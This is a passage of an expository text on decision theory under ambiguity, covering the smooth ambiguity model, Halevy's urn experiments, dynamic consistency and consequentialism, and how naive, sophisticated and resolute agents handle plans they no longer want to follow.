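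To identify μ and φ, Klibanoff and colleagues suppose that the agent can also bet on which distribution is right. These bets reveal μ and a second utility function, v, which applies to uncertainty about the distribution. The function φ converts the utility u of a sure amount into its utility v, so a concave φ means that the agent is more risk averse about which distribution is right than about lotteries. Somebody can settle such a bet about a bag of marbles by looking inside. A bet on which expert is right is harder to settle, because the venture's success or failure won't show whose probability was correct.

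The smooth model improves on maxmin by separating what the agent knows from how it feels about not knowing. A maxmin agent that uses a wide range may have little information or may just be very cautious, and we can't tell which from its choices. In the smooth model, the belief μ can stay fixed while φ changes. One family of functions is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. With the same three mixes, a bet on blue is worth 0.42 if α is 1 and 0.11 if α is 10. As α grows, the model approaches maxmin and the value of the bet approaches 0, which is what it is worth if there are no blue marbles.

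### The mixed bet under both orders

The square-root agent can now value the bet "blue if heads, yellow if tails". If the coin comes last, the chance of winning is ½ whatever the mix, so every mix scores √½ and the bet is worth 0.5. If the coin comes first and the agent values each branch separately, it has a bet on blue after heads and a bet on yellow after tails. Each is worth 0.32, so the whole bet is worth 0.32. Under the same two procedures, Segal's agent, with f(p) = p², values the bet at 0.5 when the coin comes last and 0.44 when it comes first.

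In the smooth model itself, the answer is 0.5 regardless of when the coin is tossed, because the coin is fair and independent of the bag in every distribution the agent considers. The 0.32 arises only if the agent reconsiders after seeing heads. By then it holds a plain bet on blue and would prefer a 45% chance of the prize.

Seo (2009), in *Ambiguity and Second-Order Belief*, puts both numbers in one model. Seo keeps both of Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheels but weakens their axioms so that reversal of order can fail. The agent averages over the late wheel inside φ and over the early wheel outside it. Write f for the bet on blue and g for the bet on yellow:

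coin first: ½ V(f) + ½ V(g) = 0.569, worth 0.32

coin last: Σ μ(π) φ(½ Eπ u(f) + ½ Eπ u(g)) = 0.707, worth 0.5

This also affects bets unrelated to the bag. Suppose an early coin toss decides whether the agent gets the prize or nothing. The score is ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5, which is worth 0.25, while a late toss of the same coin is worth 0.5. So Seo's agent would prefer the bet on the unknown bag, worth 0.32, to a bet on a fair coin tossed early. This preference is hard to justify if the agent can't act on the early news.

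In Seo's model, φ governs the agent's attitudes to both ambiguity and early tosses. The agent is ambiguity averse exactly when it fails to reduce compound lotteries with known probabilities. Segal's model has the same link. The smooth model doesn't, because Klibanoff and colleagues left compound lotteries with known probabilities out of the agent's options. An agent that fits the smooth model could reduce all such lotteries and still dislike a bag with unknown contents.

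Ellsberg and Raiffa disagreed about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake, and the answer depends partly on whether it is linked to failing to multiply out known probabilities. That failure looks like an arithmetic error, so if ambiguity aversion always comes with it, ambiguity aversion is probably an error too. But if many people multiply out known probabilities correctly and still avoid a bag whose contents are unknown, they may have a reason.

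### Halevy's four urns

*Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) tested the link with four urns, each holding ten balls that could be red or black. Subjects bet on a colour from each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer drew a random offer for each bet. Subjects received the offer if it exceeded their price and kept the bet otherwise. This procedure usually gives subjects an incentive to name the price the bet is worth to them. Halevy paid out on all four urns rather than on one chosen at random, so subjects could not treat the random choice as a hedge.

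The first round had 104 subjects and a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn. A second round, with more careful instructions and physical draws from pouches, had 38 subjects and a prize of $20. The table gives the average prices and the known chance of winning that each bet is worth to Segal's agent with f(p) = p² and to Seo's agent with the square root.

| Urn | Red balls | Segal's agent | Seo's agent | Price, $2 prize | Price, $20 prize |
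|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | Depends on belief | Depends on belief | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | 0 to 10, all equally likely | 0.41 | 0.42 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.25 | $0.95 | $7.74 |

An agent that reduces compound lotteries gives Urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, and an ambiguity-neutral agent gives Urns 1 and 2 the same price. Across both rounds, 23 of the 142 subjects reduced compound lotteries, and 22 of those 23 were also ambiguity neutral. If the two traits were unrelated, between 4 and 5 subjects would be expected to have both. Of the 28 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 6 did not reduce compound lotteries. Most subjects, 113 in all, had neither trait.

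Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Seventeen of the subjects priced all four urns at exactly half the prize, which may show careful calculation or only a liking for round numbers, though the link remained statistically significant in both rounds when Halevy left them out. Both tests also use the price of Urn 1, so a subject who sets that price carelessly fails both, and this alone creates some association. However, Chapman and colleagues later found the link in a representative sample of the US population, so it isn't limited to students at one Canadian university.

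Halevy sorted the subjects who failed to reduce compound lotteries by their prices for Urns 1, 3 and 4. Fifty-eight were closest to Segal's model, with similar prices for Urns 1 and 4. Another 58 were closest to a model like Seo's, in which the price keeps falling as more of the uncertainty moves into the first stage. The sorting took some judgment because 47 subjects' rankings fitted neither model exactly.

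Halevy then tested the groups using the price of Urn 2, the unknown urn, which had played no part in the sorting. In Segal's model, people who dislike ambiguity should price Urn 4 above Urn 3, and in the other model they should price it below. Halevy correlated two price differences, Urn 2 minus Urn 1 and Urn 4 minus Urn 3, and the correlations had the predicted signs. In the $2 round, the correlation was −0.62 in the group matching Segal's model and 0.45 in the other group. In the $20 round, it was −0.77 and 0.59. Here too, the price of Urn 1 enters both the sorting and the test, which may account for part of the pattern.

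Yoram Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp offered one explanation for the second group in 2005. They suggested that people learn to avoid uncertain urns when making several draws from the same urn, and carry the rule over to a single draw, where it no longer applies. Suppose you draw twice from the same urn, putting the ball back in between, and win a prize for each correct colour. With Urn 1, you win both prizes 25% of the time, one prize 50% of the time and nothing 25% of the time. With Urn 4, you win both or nothing, with even chances. The average is the same but the spread is much wider, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer Urn 1.

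### Reducing without being neutral

Earlier work had cast doubt on a tight link. In 1992, Michele Bernasconi and Graham Loomes replaced the ambiguity in another of Ellsberg's examples with a compound lottery and found less of Ellsberg's pattern than ambiguity usually produces.

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, repeated Halevy's comparison with 115 students in France and a prize of €50. Seventy-five were advanced engineering students at an elite school, and the other 40 came from other fields. Each urn held two balls. To fill the ambiguous urn, one participant drew two covered balls, in front of everyone, from a bag of 12 red and black balls in unknown proportion. To match the ambiguous bet as closely as possible, the experimenters also included a compound lottery that copied this process with a bag whose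 contents the subjects could see.

The link was still there. Thirteen people both reduced and were ambiguity neutral, when chance alone would give between 4 and 5. But it had many more exceptions:

| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who reduced | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, not ambiguity neutral | 1 | 4 |
| Subjects who were ambiguity neutral | 28 | 30 |
| Of these, did not reduce | 6 | 17 |

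The evidence is stronger for the second kind of exception. More than half of the ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries, compared with about a fifth in Halevy's data, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These failures are a problem for Seo's model, in which ambiguity-neutral agents always reduce compound lotteries.

The four people who reduced compound lotteries and still disliked ambiguity matter more for whether ambiguity aversion is an error, but there are only four of them. All four were among the 11 engineers who reduced. The engineers, who were trained in mathematics, reduced no more often than the others (about 15% in both groups) and were less often ambiguity neutral (20% against 37.5%), which would be surprising if ambiguity aversion were just bad arithmetic. Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite a 2012 follow-up by Halevy, in which 20% to 30%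 of subjects were still not neutral towards ambiguity after learning how to reduce compound lotteries.

Another study by the same team, with 94 different students, measured how much less people pay for a compound lottery than for a simple one with the same overall chance of winning. The average discount on a €50 prize was €0.36 when that chance was 1/12, €1.20 when it was ½ and €2.23 when it was 11/12. A single test at even chances, like Halevy's, would miss this trend. The trend was statistically significant only among subjects who saw the compound lotteries before the simple ones, so presentation order also mattered. When all the risk resolved in the first of the two stages, the average discount was only €0.66 and not statistically significant, which fits Segal's agent better than Seo's.

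*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) may explain some of the disagreement. Most of its subjects, who were students and policy makers, reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were known and simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity and to compound uncertainty were again closely related, but the relation was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when it was objective. On this evidence, people may well think of an unknown bag as a lottery over lotteries but treat their own guesses about the mix differently from probabilities they are given, roughly as the agent in the smooth model does.

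### How far is an agent from reducing?

These counts depend on exact equality. A subject who prices two urns at $1.00 and $1.02 is counted as failing to reduce, just like one who prices them at $1.00 and $0.10. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, replace the yes-or-no axiom with one that takes the size of a violation into account.

Their method measures every lottery against a chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise. Suppose the prizes are €10, €5 and nothing, and the agent finds €5 for certain as good as a 60% chance of €10. A coin toss between €5 and nothing should then be as good as a 30% chance of €10. If the agent says 27%, it is off by 0.03. In general, let the agent be indifferent between a lottery p₀ and a chance α₀ of the best prize, between p₁ and a chance α₁, and between the mixture λp₀ + (1 − λ)p₁ and a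 chance α. The agent satisfies ε-reduction if, for all such lotteries and all weights λ,

|α − (λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁)| < ε

Chambers and Echenique prove that, under some standard conditions, the choices of such an agent are close to those of an expected utility maximiser. On a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best, a utility function that fits the agent's choices differs from an expected utility function by less than ε(n − 1), where n is the number of possible prizes. With three prizes and an ε of 0.05, the two functions are always less than 0.1 apart, so the agent will choose one lottery over another if its expected utility is at least 0.2 higher. Conversely, if the two functions are always less than ε apart, the agent satisfies the axiom with 4ε in place of ε.

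In the theorem, the mixture is a one-stage lottery whose probabilities have already been multiplied out. When the only outcomes are a single prize and nothing, as with the marbles, any agent that prefers a higher chance of winning satisfies the axiom automatically. To detect an agent like Segal's or Seo's, an experimenter therefore has to present the two stages separately. The same subtraction still gives a sensible measure in this two-stage version, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Suppose somebody fills the bag by picking one of the three mixes at random and tells the square-root agent so. The bets on the separate mixes are worth 0, ½ and 1, which average 0.5. If the agent treats these known chances as it treats its own beliefs, it values the whole bet at 0.32, which is 0.18 below the average.

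Chambers and Echenique show that the size of the stakes can matter for ambiguous acts. Take a risk-neutral maxmin agent who thinks the share of blue lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With a prize of €5, it values a bet on either colour at €1.25 and an even mixture of the two at €2.50. With a prize of €500, the difference grows from €1.25 to €125. No expected utility function stays within a fixed distance of this agent's valuations at all stakes. Some versions of the smooth model do have a nearby expected utility function, because their φ becomes closer to linear as the amounts get larger.

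Because a language model's choices are noisy, measuring the size of a gap is also more useful than giving a pass-or-fail verdict. *Sparks of Rationality* covers four axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) covers others, such as whether a choice stays the same when the options are relabeled. But it seems that no one has published an experiment in which a language model chooses between a compound lottery and its one-stage equivalent.

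## Can an ambiguity-averse agent keep its plans and also ignore what can no longer happen?

The maxmin program had planned to keep its mixed bet, but it gave the bet up once the coin landed heads because it ignored what could no longer happen. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule also ignores what can no longer happen, but it still keeps its plans. Under fairly standard conditions, no other kind of agent can do both.

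### The two requirements

Let E be an event that the agent might learn and doesn't regard as impossible. The notation f ≿ g means that the agent finds f at least as good as g before any news, and "f ≿ g given E" means that it does so after learning E.

Dynamic consistency concerns acts that differ only if E happens. If f and g pay the same in every state outside E, then

f ≿ g if and only if f ≿ g given E.

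A choice between two such acts is in effect a plan for E, since it makes no difference in any other case.

Consequentialism concerns acts that differ only if E doesn't happen. If f and g pay the same in every state in E, then

f ∼ g given E.

Some papers use a stronger version of dynamic consistency that implies consequentialism. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) compare g with a hybrid act that yields what f yields in E and what g yields elsewhere. The agent must find the hybrid at least as good as g exactly when f ≿ g given E. If f and g yield the same outcomes in E, the hybrid is g, so f ≿ g given E. Swapping f and g gives the reverse, so the agent is indifferent between them given E, as consequentialism requires. An agent may therefore keep all its plans and fail this stronger test only because it still cares about what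 might have happened.

### From the two requirements to expected utility

Suppose f and g pay the same outside E. Let f′ and g′ be the acts we get by changing that common payoff, for example from €0 to €5.

1. By dynamic consistency, f ≿ g before the news if and only if f ≿ g given E.
2. In E, f′ pays the same as f, and g′ the same as g. By consequentialism, f ≿ g given E if and only if f′ ≿ g′ given E.
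3. By dynamic consistency again, f′ ≿ g′ given E if and only if f′ ≿ g′ before the news.

So the payment that the two acts share outside E never affects the choice between them. This is Savage's sure-thing principle, and an agent that satisfies it for every event, along with Savage's other axioms, maximises subjective expected utility.

Bayes' rule follows too. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s. When it compares two acts that have the same outcomes outside E, the states outside E cancel, and it prefers the act with the larger sum of p(s)u(s) over the states in E, where u(s) is the utility of the act's outcome in s. Dynamic consistency requires it to rank the acts the same way after learning E. Dividing both sums by p(E) preserves the ranking and turns each p(s) into p(s)/p(E), the probability Bayes' rule assigns. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002)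 gave the first explicit proof of these links in a setting where all the probabilities are subjective. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

The theorem also rules out agents that assign a single probability to each event but don't update by Bayes' rule. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach 2021) models an agent that moves only part of the way from its old probabilities to the Bayesian ones. Suppose it thinks a ball is equally likely to be red, black or yellow, learns that the ball is not yellow, and moves halfway. Its probabilities are then 5/12 for red, 5/12 for black and 1/6 for yellow. It would pay extra to turn a bet on red into a bet on "red or yellow", even though it has learned that the ball is not yellow.

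### The urn with three colours

Ellsberg's paper has a second example, in which an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. There are four bets with the same prize, which has a utility of 1.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

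An ambiguity-averse agent typically prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases it chooses the bet with a known chance of winning.

Take a maxmin program that knows only what the urn's description implies. Its probability for red is 1/3, its probability b for black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and its probability for yellow is 2/3 − b. Before any news,

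black or yellow: min over b of (b + 2/3 − b) = 2/3

red or yellow: min over b of (1/3 + 2/3 − b) = 1/3

Now somebody draws a ball and tells the program that the ball is not yellow. Under prior-by-prior updating, the program applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its range. Its probability of black becomes b/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and its probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1.

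| Bet | Value before the news | Value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The program planned to bet on "black or yellow", but after learning that the ball is not yellow, it prefers "red or yellow". The two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so its preference has reversed in the only case where the choice between them matters.

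The reason, as with the coin, is that the news removes yellow as a hedge for black. Every ball that isn't red is black or yellow, so a bet on both colors covers exactly 60 balls whatever the mixture.

Bastianello and colleagues apply the example to climate policy. A group of climate scientists knows that the probability of low climate sensitivity is 1/3, but knows nothing about how the remaining 2/3 divides between medium and high. The decision maker follows the scientists when they all rank two policies the same way, and otherwise picks the policy with the better worst case. Because the scientists' range of probabilities is the same as the program's, the decision maker may also regret a choice after learning new information.

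An ambiguity-averse agent can still reverse a plan if it uses maximum likelihood updating instead of prior-by-prior updating. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) compares the two rules. Under maximum likelihood updating, an agent keeps only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what it has just learned. "Not yellow" was most likely if the urn has no yellow balls, so the agent concludes that b was 2/3. It now values "black or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at 1/3, so it keeps its plan to choose "black or yellow". But it also values black at 2/3 and red at 1/3, so it now prefers black, although it preferred red before the news.

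In fact, no updating rule will help. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, list everything an agent with Ellsberg's preferences could choose after the news, without assuming any model of ambiguity. In the colours used here, the possibilities are:

| Red or black? | "Red or yellow" or "black or yellow"? | Dynamically consistent | Consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
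| Red | Black or yellow | Yes | No |
| Red | Red or yellow | No | Yes |
| Black | Black or yellow | No | Yes |
| Black | Red or yellow | No | No |

Once yellow is impossible, both choices are between red and black, so a consequentialist agent must choose the same way in both, even though it planned to choose differently. Most of the ambiguity-averse people in the experiment gave up the plan.

Hill, in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, objects that arguments of this kind rest on the assumption that the agent plans for objective events, such as "the ball is not yellow". An agent might divide up the future in some other way, and then its earlier choice between the two bets need not be its plan for what to choose after learning that the ball is not yellow. That may well be true of people, who often can't tell what they will think after hearing something. The objection seems weaker for a program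 with a fixed range and a fixed updating rule, because it can calculate in advance what it will prefer.

### The same conflict with known chances

The same problem can arise without ambiguity. In the common-ratio problem, many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility allows either preference but not both, because multiplying both sides of a comparison by ¼ can't reverse it.

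Now put the problem in a tree with two stages:

```
chance --- 3/4 --- nothing
   |
   +------ 1/4 --- choice --- 3,000 for certain
                      |
                      +------ chance --- 4/5 --- 4,000
                                 |
                                 +------ 1/5 --- nothing
```

At the start, a plan to take the 3,000 gives a 25% chance of 3,000, and a plan to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000. Somebody with the usual preferences plans to gamble. If they reach the choice, they can have 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and they prefer the certain 3,000.

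A program can behave this way without noise or confusion. For example, it could value a chance p of winning an amount x at xp/(2 − p), which equals x when the win is certain and is less than the expected value px when the win is possible but uncertain.

| Lottery | Value |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,667 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 429 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 444 |

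Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes another example, which Howard Raiffa gave in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent will draw one at 9:00. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a prize Q. If it is white, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the agent has to announce what it would choose if the ball is white, and at 9:05, having drawn a white ball, it chooses.

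If Q is $1 million, the safe option at 8:55 guarantees $1 million, and most people prefer it. If Q is nothing, the options are an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the chance at $5 million. Raiffa asked whether the choice at 9:05 should depend on a prize that the agent can no longer win. Someone who answers no must choose the same option at 9:05 for both values of Q, which breaks one of the two announcements. Q has the same role as the payment for yellow in Ellsberg's urn.

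With known chances, we can also question reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that the agent judges its plans by multiplying the chances across stages. An agent like Segal's works backwards instead. It sees from the start that it prefers the 3,000 at the choice point, so it plans to take the 3,000 and does. It keeps its plan and ignores the past, but it treats the tree differently from a one-stage choice between the same overall chances.

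### Hammond's decision trees

So far, nothing shows that an agent ought to satisfy both requirements. The economist Peter Hammond argued in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) that a rational agent choosing in decision trees will maximize expected utility. Hammond's agent has a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice point, and the rule must meet three conditions.

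- If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever shape the trees have.
- At any choice point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- The rule covers every finite tree that anyone could build from the available consequences.

Hammond calls the first condition consequentialism, but in the rest of this section the term refers to a requirement closer to the second.

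The common-ratio problem illustrates the argument. In the two-stage tree, the agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The tree offers the same consequences as a single choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, so by the first condition the agent must end up with the same lottery in both. By the second condition, it must choose within the tree as it would if that choice were the whole problem. An agent that takes 3,000 over the 80% chance must therefore also take the 25% chance over the 20% chance. The third condition extends this reasoning to all lotteries and all probabilities, which gives the independence axiom of expected utility. If an uncertain event replaces the first chance move, the result is the sure-thing principle. Adding continuity, so that small changes in the odds can't suddenly make an acceptable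 option unacceptable, gives expected utility.

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) says that inconsistent planning is irrelevant because only the agent's actual move at each point counts. He also says that his result excludes the preferences in Ellsberg's examples and in Gilboa and Schmeidler's work. To answer him, an agent with such preferences has to deny that the rest of the decision tree is a new problem, not just promise to stick to its plan.

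Hammond defends this claim by appealing to regret, using an example from Savage. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and a man is inclined to add the radio because the extra cost looks small next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, so adding it would be a mistake. Had he bought the radio, his regret would have differed from that of someone who took a good bet and lost, because he could have foreseen the mistake.

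The radio is a good example of a mistake, but it doesn't settle the question about uncertainty. The man ends up with the same car, radio and bank balance however he thinks about the purchase. An agent that bet on "black or yellow" and hears that the ball isn't yellow will regret its bet only if it now judges the bet by red and black alone. Hammond's framework requires the agent to judge it this way, because it defines preferences after an event only over what the agent can still receive. The framework also treats a lottery that comes before an uncertain event as a mixture worked out state by state, which in effect assumes reversal of order. An ambiguity-averse agent that rejects that axiom therefore rejects an assumption on which Hammond's theorems rest.

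Hammond's usual answer to such worries is that anything that ought to affect the decision, including regret and even the decision process, belongs in the description of the consequences. Somebody who would hate to gamble and lose when they could have had 3,000 can list "nothing, after turning down 3,000" as a separate consequence. But then the two-stage tree and the one-stage choice have different consequences, and the first condition no longer connects them. The third condition also becomes harder to accept, because it requires a view on trees in which the agent receives "nothing, after turning down 3,000" though nobody offered the 3,000. Hammond's argument seems strong if consequences are amounts of money, but it seems to imply rather little if they can include the agent's history.

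*Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* follows Robin Cubitt in splitting the case into dynamic consistency, separability (treating the rest of the tree as a new problem) and reduction of sequential choice. The maxmin program gives up dynamic consistency and Segal's agent gives up reduction, while Mark Machina proposed giving up separability.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that it makes no sense to impose consequentialism on agents that don't maximise expected utility. What such agents get in one event can affect how much they want something in another, just as what someone had for lunch can affect what they want for dinner. Machina regards a risk that didn't materialise as "consumed (or 'borne')" rather than irrelevant.

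In practice, the agent keeps using its original valuation, with the branches it didn't take left in. Let V be the value of a lottery. At the choice point in the common-ratio tree, the agent has already borne a ¾ chance of getting nothing, so it compares

V(nothing with chance ¾, 3,000 with chance ¼)

V(nothing with chance ¾ + 1/20, 4,000 with chance 1/5)

The program above compared these same lotteries at the start. It values them at 429 and 444, so it gambles, as planned. In the three-colour urn, a maxmin program that reasons this way still values "black or yellow" at 2/3 after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

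Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but thinks it fairer to toss a coin. Abigail wins. Benjamin says his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. She refuses, because Benjamin has had his chance. Most people would agree with her, and her reason depends on something that can no longer happen, which is Benjamin winning that toss. But Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, points out that her motive is fairness, not her attitude to risk. Hammond could treat "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" as a separate consequence. The example shows that the past can matter, but it isn't clear that it matters in the same way to somebody who only wants money.

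The urn offers a better case for Machina. Suppose an agent faces the same urn many times, with the ball replaced after each draw. If it always keeps its bet on "black or yellow", it wins about 60 draws in every 90, whatever the mix of black and yellow. If it switches to "red or yellow" whenever it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it could win anywhere from about 30 to all 90. But among the draws that aren't yellow, switching wins at least about a third, while keeping the bet on black might win none. An agent that cares about its record over all the draws has good reason to keep its plan, even though switching looks better each time it hears that the ball isn't yellow.

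Wakker is more worried about how much the agent has to remember. Expected utility maximisers can forget what didn't happen. As Galanis notes, dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are the basis of backward induction and dynamic programming, which solve a decision tree from its last choices to its first. Without consequentialism, the agent's next move can depend on any of the events that could have happened but didn't.

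It can even depend on choices that the agent never got to make. In a simplified version of one of Wakker's examples, a coin toss leads to one of two choices, and each is between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100. With standard estimates of how people distort probabilities, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Take the $40 after heads and after tails | 25.7 |
| Gamble after heads and after tails | 24.2 |
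| Gamble after one and take the $40 after the other | 23.9 |

If the coin lands heads, the agent should choose between the gamble and the $40 as it would have after tails. But nobody will ever find out what it would have done after tails, and Wakker notes that some readers will think such "vacuous promises" shouldn't affect the decision. The usual approach is to hold the unmade choice fixed at the choice in the best original plan. Wakker argues that the agent should instead reconsider the choice after tails together with the one it faces, since the reason for one depends on the other. In this example that favours the $40, but it also requires the agent to remember the options it would have had after tails, as well as the payments.

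Kim Border and Uzi Segal found a further problem in 1994. If an agent values lotteries smoothly and holds fixed what it would have had in the other branches, its choices come closer to expected utility the less likely its present situation was at the start. The program above, for example, prefers 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 when that is the whole problem, but prefers the gamble whenever its chance of reaching the choice was below ½. After a long enough history, almost any situation the agent is in was very unlikely at the start. So an agent that follows Machina's advice over a lifetime would end up behaving much like an expected utility maximiser, which is an odd result for advice meant to defend departures from expected utility. Wakker shows that this need not happen if the agent also reconsiders the choices it didn't get to make.

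## What does an agent do, and lose, when it no longer wants to follow its plan?

Before any news, the maxmin program values "black or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at 1/3. Suppose it gets the prize if the ball is yellow, and otherwise learns that the ball isn't yellow and must choose between red and black. It plans to choose black, but once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will prefer red.

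What the agent does then depends on whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. The program that swapped its even chance for a 45% chance after seeing heads was naive. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and considers only the plans it will actually carry out. A resolute agent sticks to the plan it made, even though it would choose differently if it started afresh.

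### Three agents and a safe option

If the program has no other choice to make, the naive and sophisticated versions both end up with "red or yellow", and the only difference is that the sophisticated one saw it coming. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, adds a safe option that separates them. In the colours used here, it pays half the prize's utility if the ball is red or black and all of it if the ball is yellow. The agent must take or refuse this option before the news. If b is the probability of black, the safe option is worth

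½(1/3 + b) + (2/3 − b) = 5/6 − ½b

The worst case is b = 2/3, which gives 1/2.

| Agent | What it does | Value before the news |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses the safe option, planning to choose black, then chooses red | 1/3 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the safe option, because it knows it would choose red | 1/2 |
| Resolute | Refuses the safe option and chooses black | 2/3 |

These values are worst cases, so they don't measure how often each agent wins. If the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, all three agents average 2/3. The naive agent does worse than the resolute one if there are few yellow balls and better if there are many. It has lost the protection against the worst case that it wanted when it made the plan.

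### Consistent planning

The economist Robert Strotz proposed the sophisticated approach in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. Strotz's consistent planner chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". To find that plan, the planner works out what it will do at the last choice in the tree, then takes that as fixed when it considers the choice before. Ulysses reasoned this way when he had himself tied to the mast.

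An agent's sophistication is hard to observe because its predictions about itself are hidden. Economists have often treated the agent as a series of separate selves playing a game against one another, and Strotz described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals". Siniscalchi instead looks at how a single agent ranks whole decision trees before anything happens. For example, three trees might all pay the prize if the ball is yellow. If the agent learns that it isn't, the first tree lets it bet only on black, the second only on red, and the third on either.

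Both the naive and the sophisticated program value the black-only tree at 2/3 and the red-only tree at 1/3. The naive program values the tree with both options at 2/3 because it expects to choose black, while the sophisticated program values it at 1/3 because it expects to choose red. The sophisticated program would like to commit to black, but gains nothing from having black available without that commitment. An experimenter could therefore tell the two programs apart by what they would pay for each tree.

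Siniscalchi proves that an agent behaves as a consistent planner if its rankings of trees follow this pattern and meet some auxiliary conditions. The result holds for any attitude to ambiguity and any way of updating. Cases where the later self is indifferent need a separate axiom. If the sophistication axiom also covered them, it would bring back a version of the sure-thing principle for most known models, which would again rule out Ellsberg's preferences.

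### Paying to commit, or not to know

Without the safe option, the sophisticated program can expect only 1/3 of the prize's utility from a tree that could have given it 2/3. It would therefore give up as much as 1/3 of the prize's utility to have red removed from its later options. If utility is proportional to money and the prize is €5, that is €1.67. With the safe option, it would give up at most 1/6 of the prize's utility.

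It can also protect its plan by staying ignorant. If nobody tells the program whether the ball is yellow, it still prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" when it comes to choose. It would give up as much as 1/3 of the prize's utility to avoid being told, even though the information is true, relevant and free. An expected utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule would never give up anything to avoid free information, since at worst the information makes no difference to what it chooses.

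### How a trader could charge the naive agent

The naive program won't pay to avoid information, because it doesn't predict that it will abandon its plan. Suppose it holds the bet on "red or yellow" and a trader approaches it.

1. The trader offers to exchange this bet for "black or yellow", for a fee of 0.1 (with the prize worth 1). The program compares 1/3 with 2/3 − 0.1, and accepts.
2. Somebody draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow.
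3. If it isn't, the trader offers to exchange black for red for another 0.1. The program now values black at 0 and red at 1/3, so it accepts again.

If the ball is yellow, the program wins the prize, as it would have with its original bet, but it has paid 0.1. If the ball isn't yellow, the program is back to its original bet on red and has paid 0.2. It would have been better off refusing both offers, whatever the colour of the ball. Each fee could be anything below 1/3, so the trader can make nearly 1/3 if the ball is yellow and nearly 2/3 if it is red or black.

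The trader doesn't need to know what is in the urn. The philosopher Rabinowicz describes arguments of this kind as involving a clever bookie "who doesn't know more than the agent herself". But the trader must know how the agent will rank the bets after the news, and be able to trade at that moment. If the agent is resolute and refuses the second exchange, the trader is left with red against the agent's black and may lose money. The trader can calculate the reversal if the agent is a program whose rule is public, and could perhaps rehearse the trades on another copy if the agent is a language model.

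The trick also works only once per draw. After the second exchange, the program keeps red, so the trader can earn more only after a new draw and a new announcement.

### McClennen's case for sticking to the plan

A resolute program gets the 2/3 without paying anyone. This is the core of the philosopher Edward McClennen's case for resolute choice, which he set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The sophisticated agent treats its later self as an obstacle and spends resources getting around it. An agent that can simply carry out its plan does better by the sophisticated agent's own standards, so it seems odd to call the sophisticated agent more rational.

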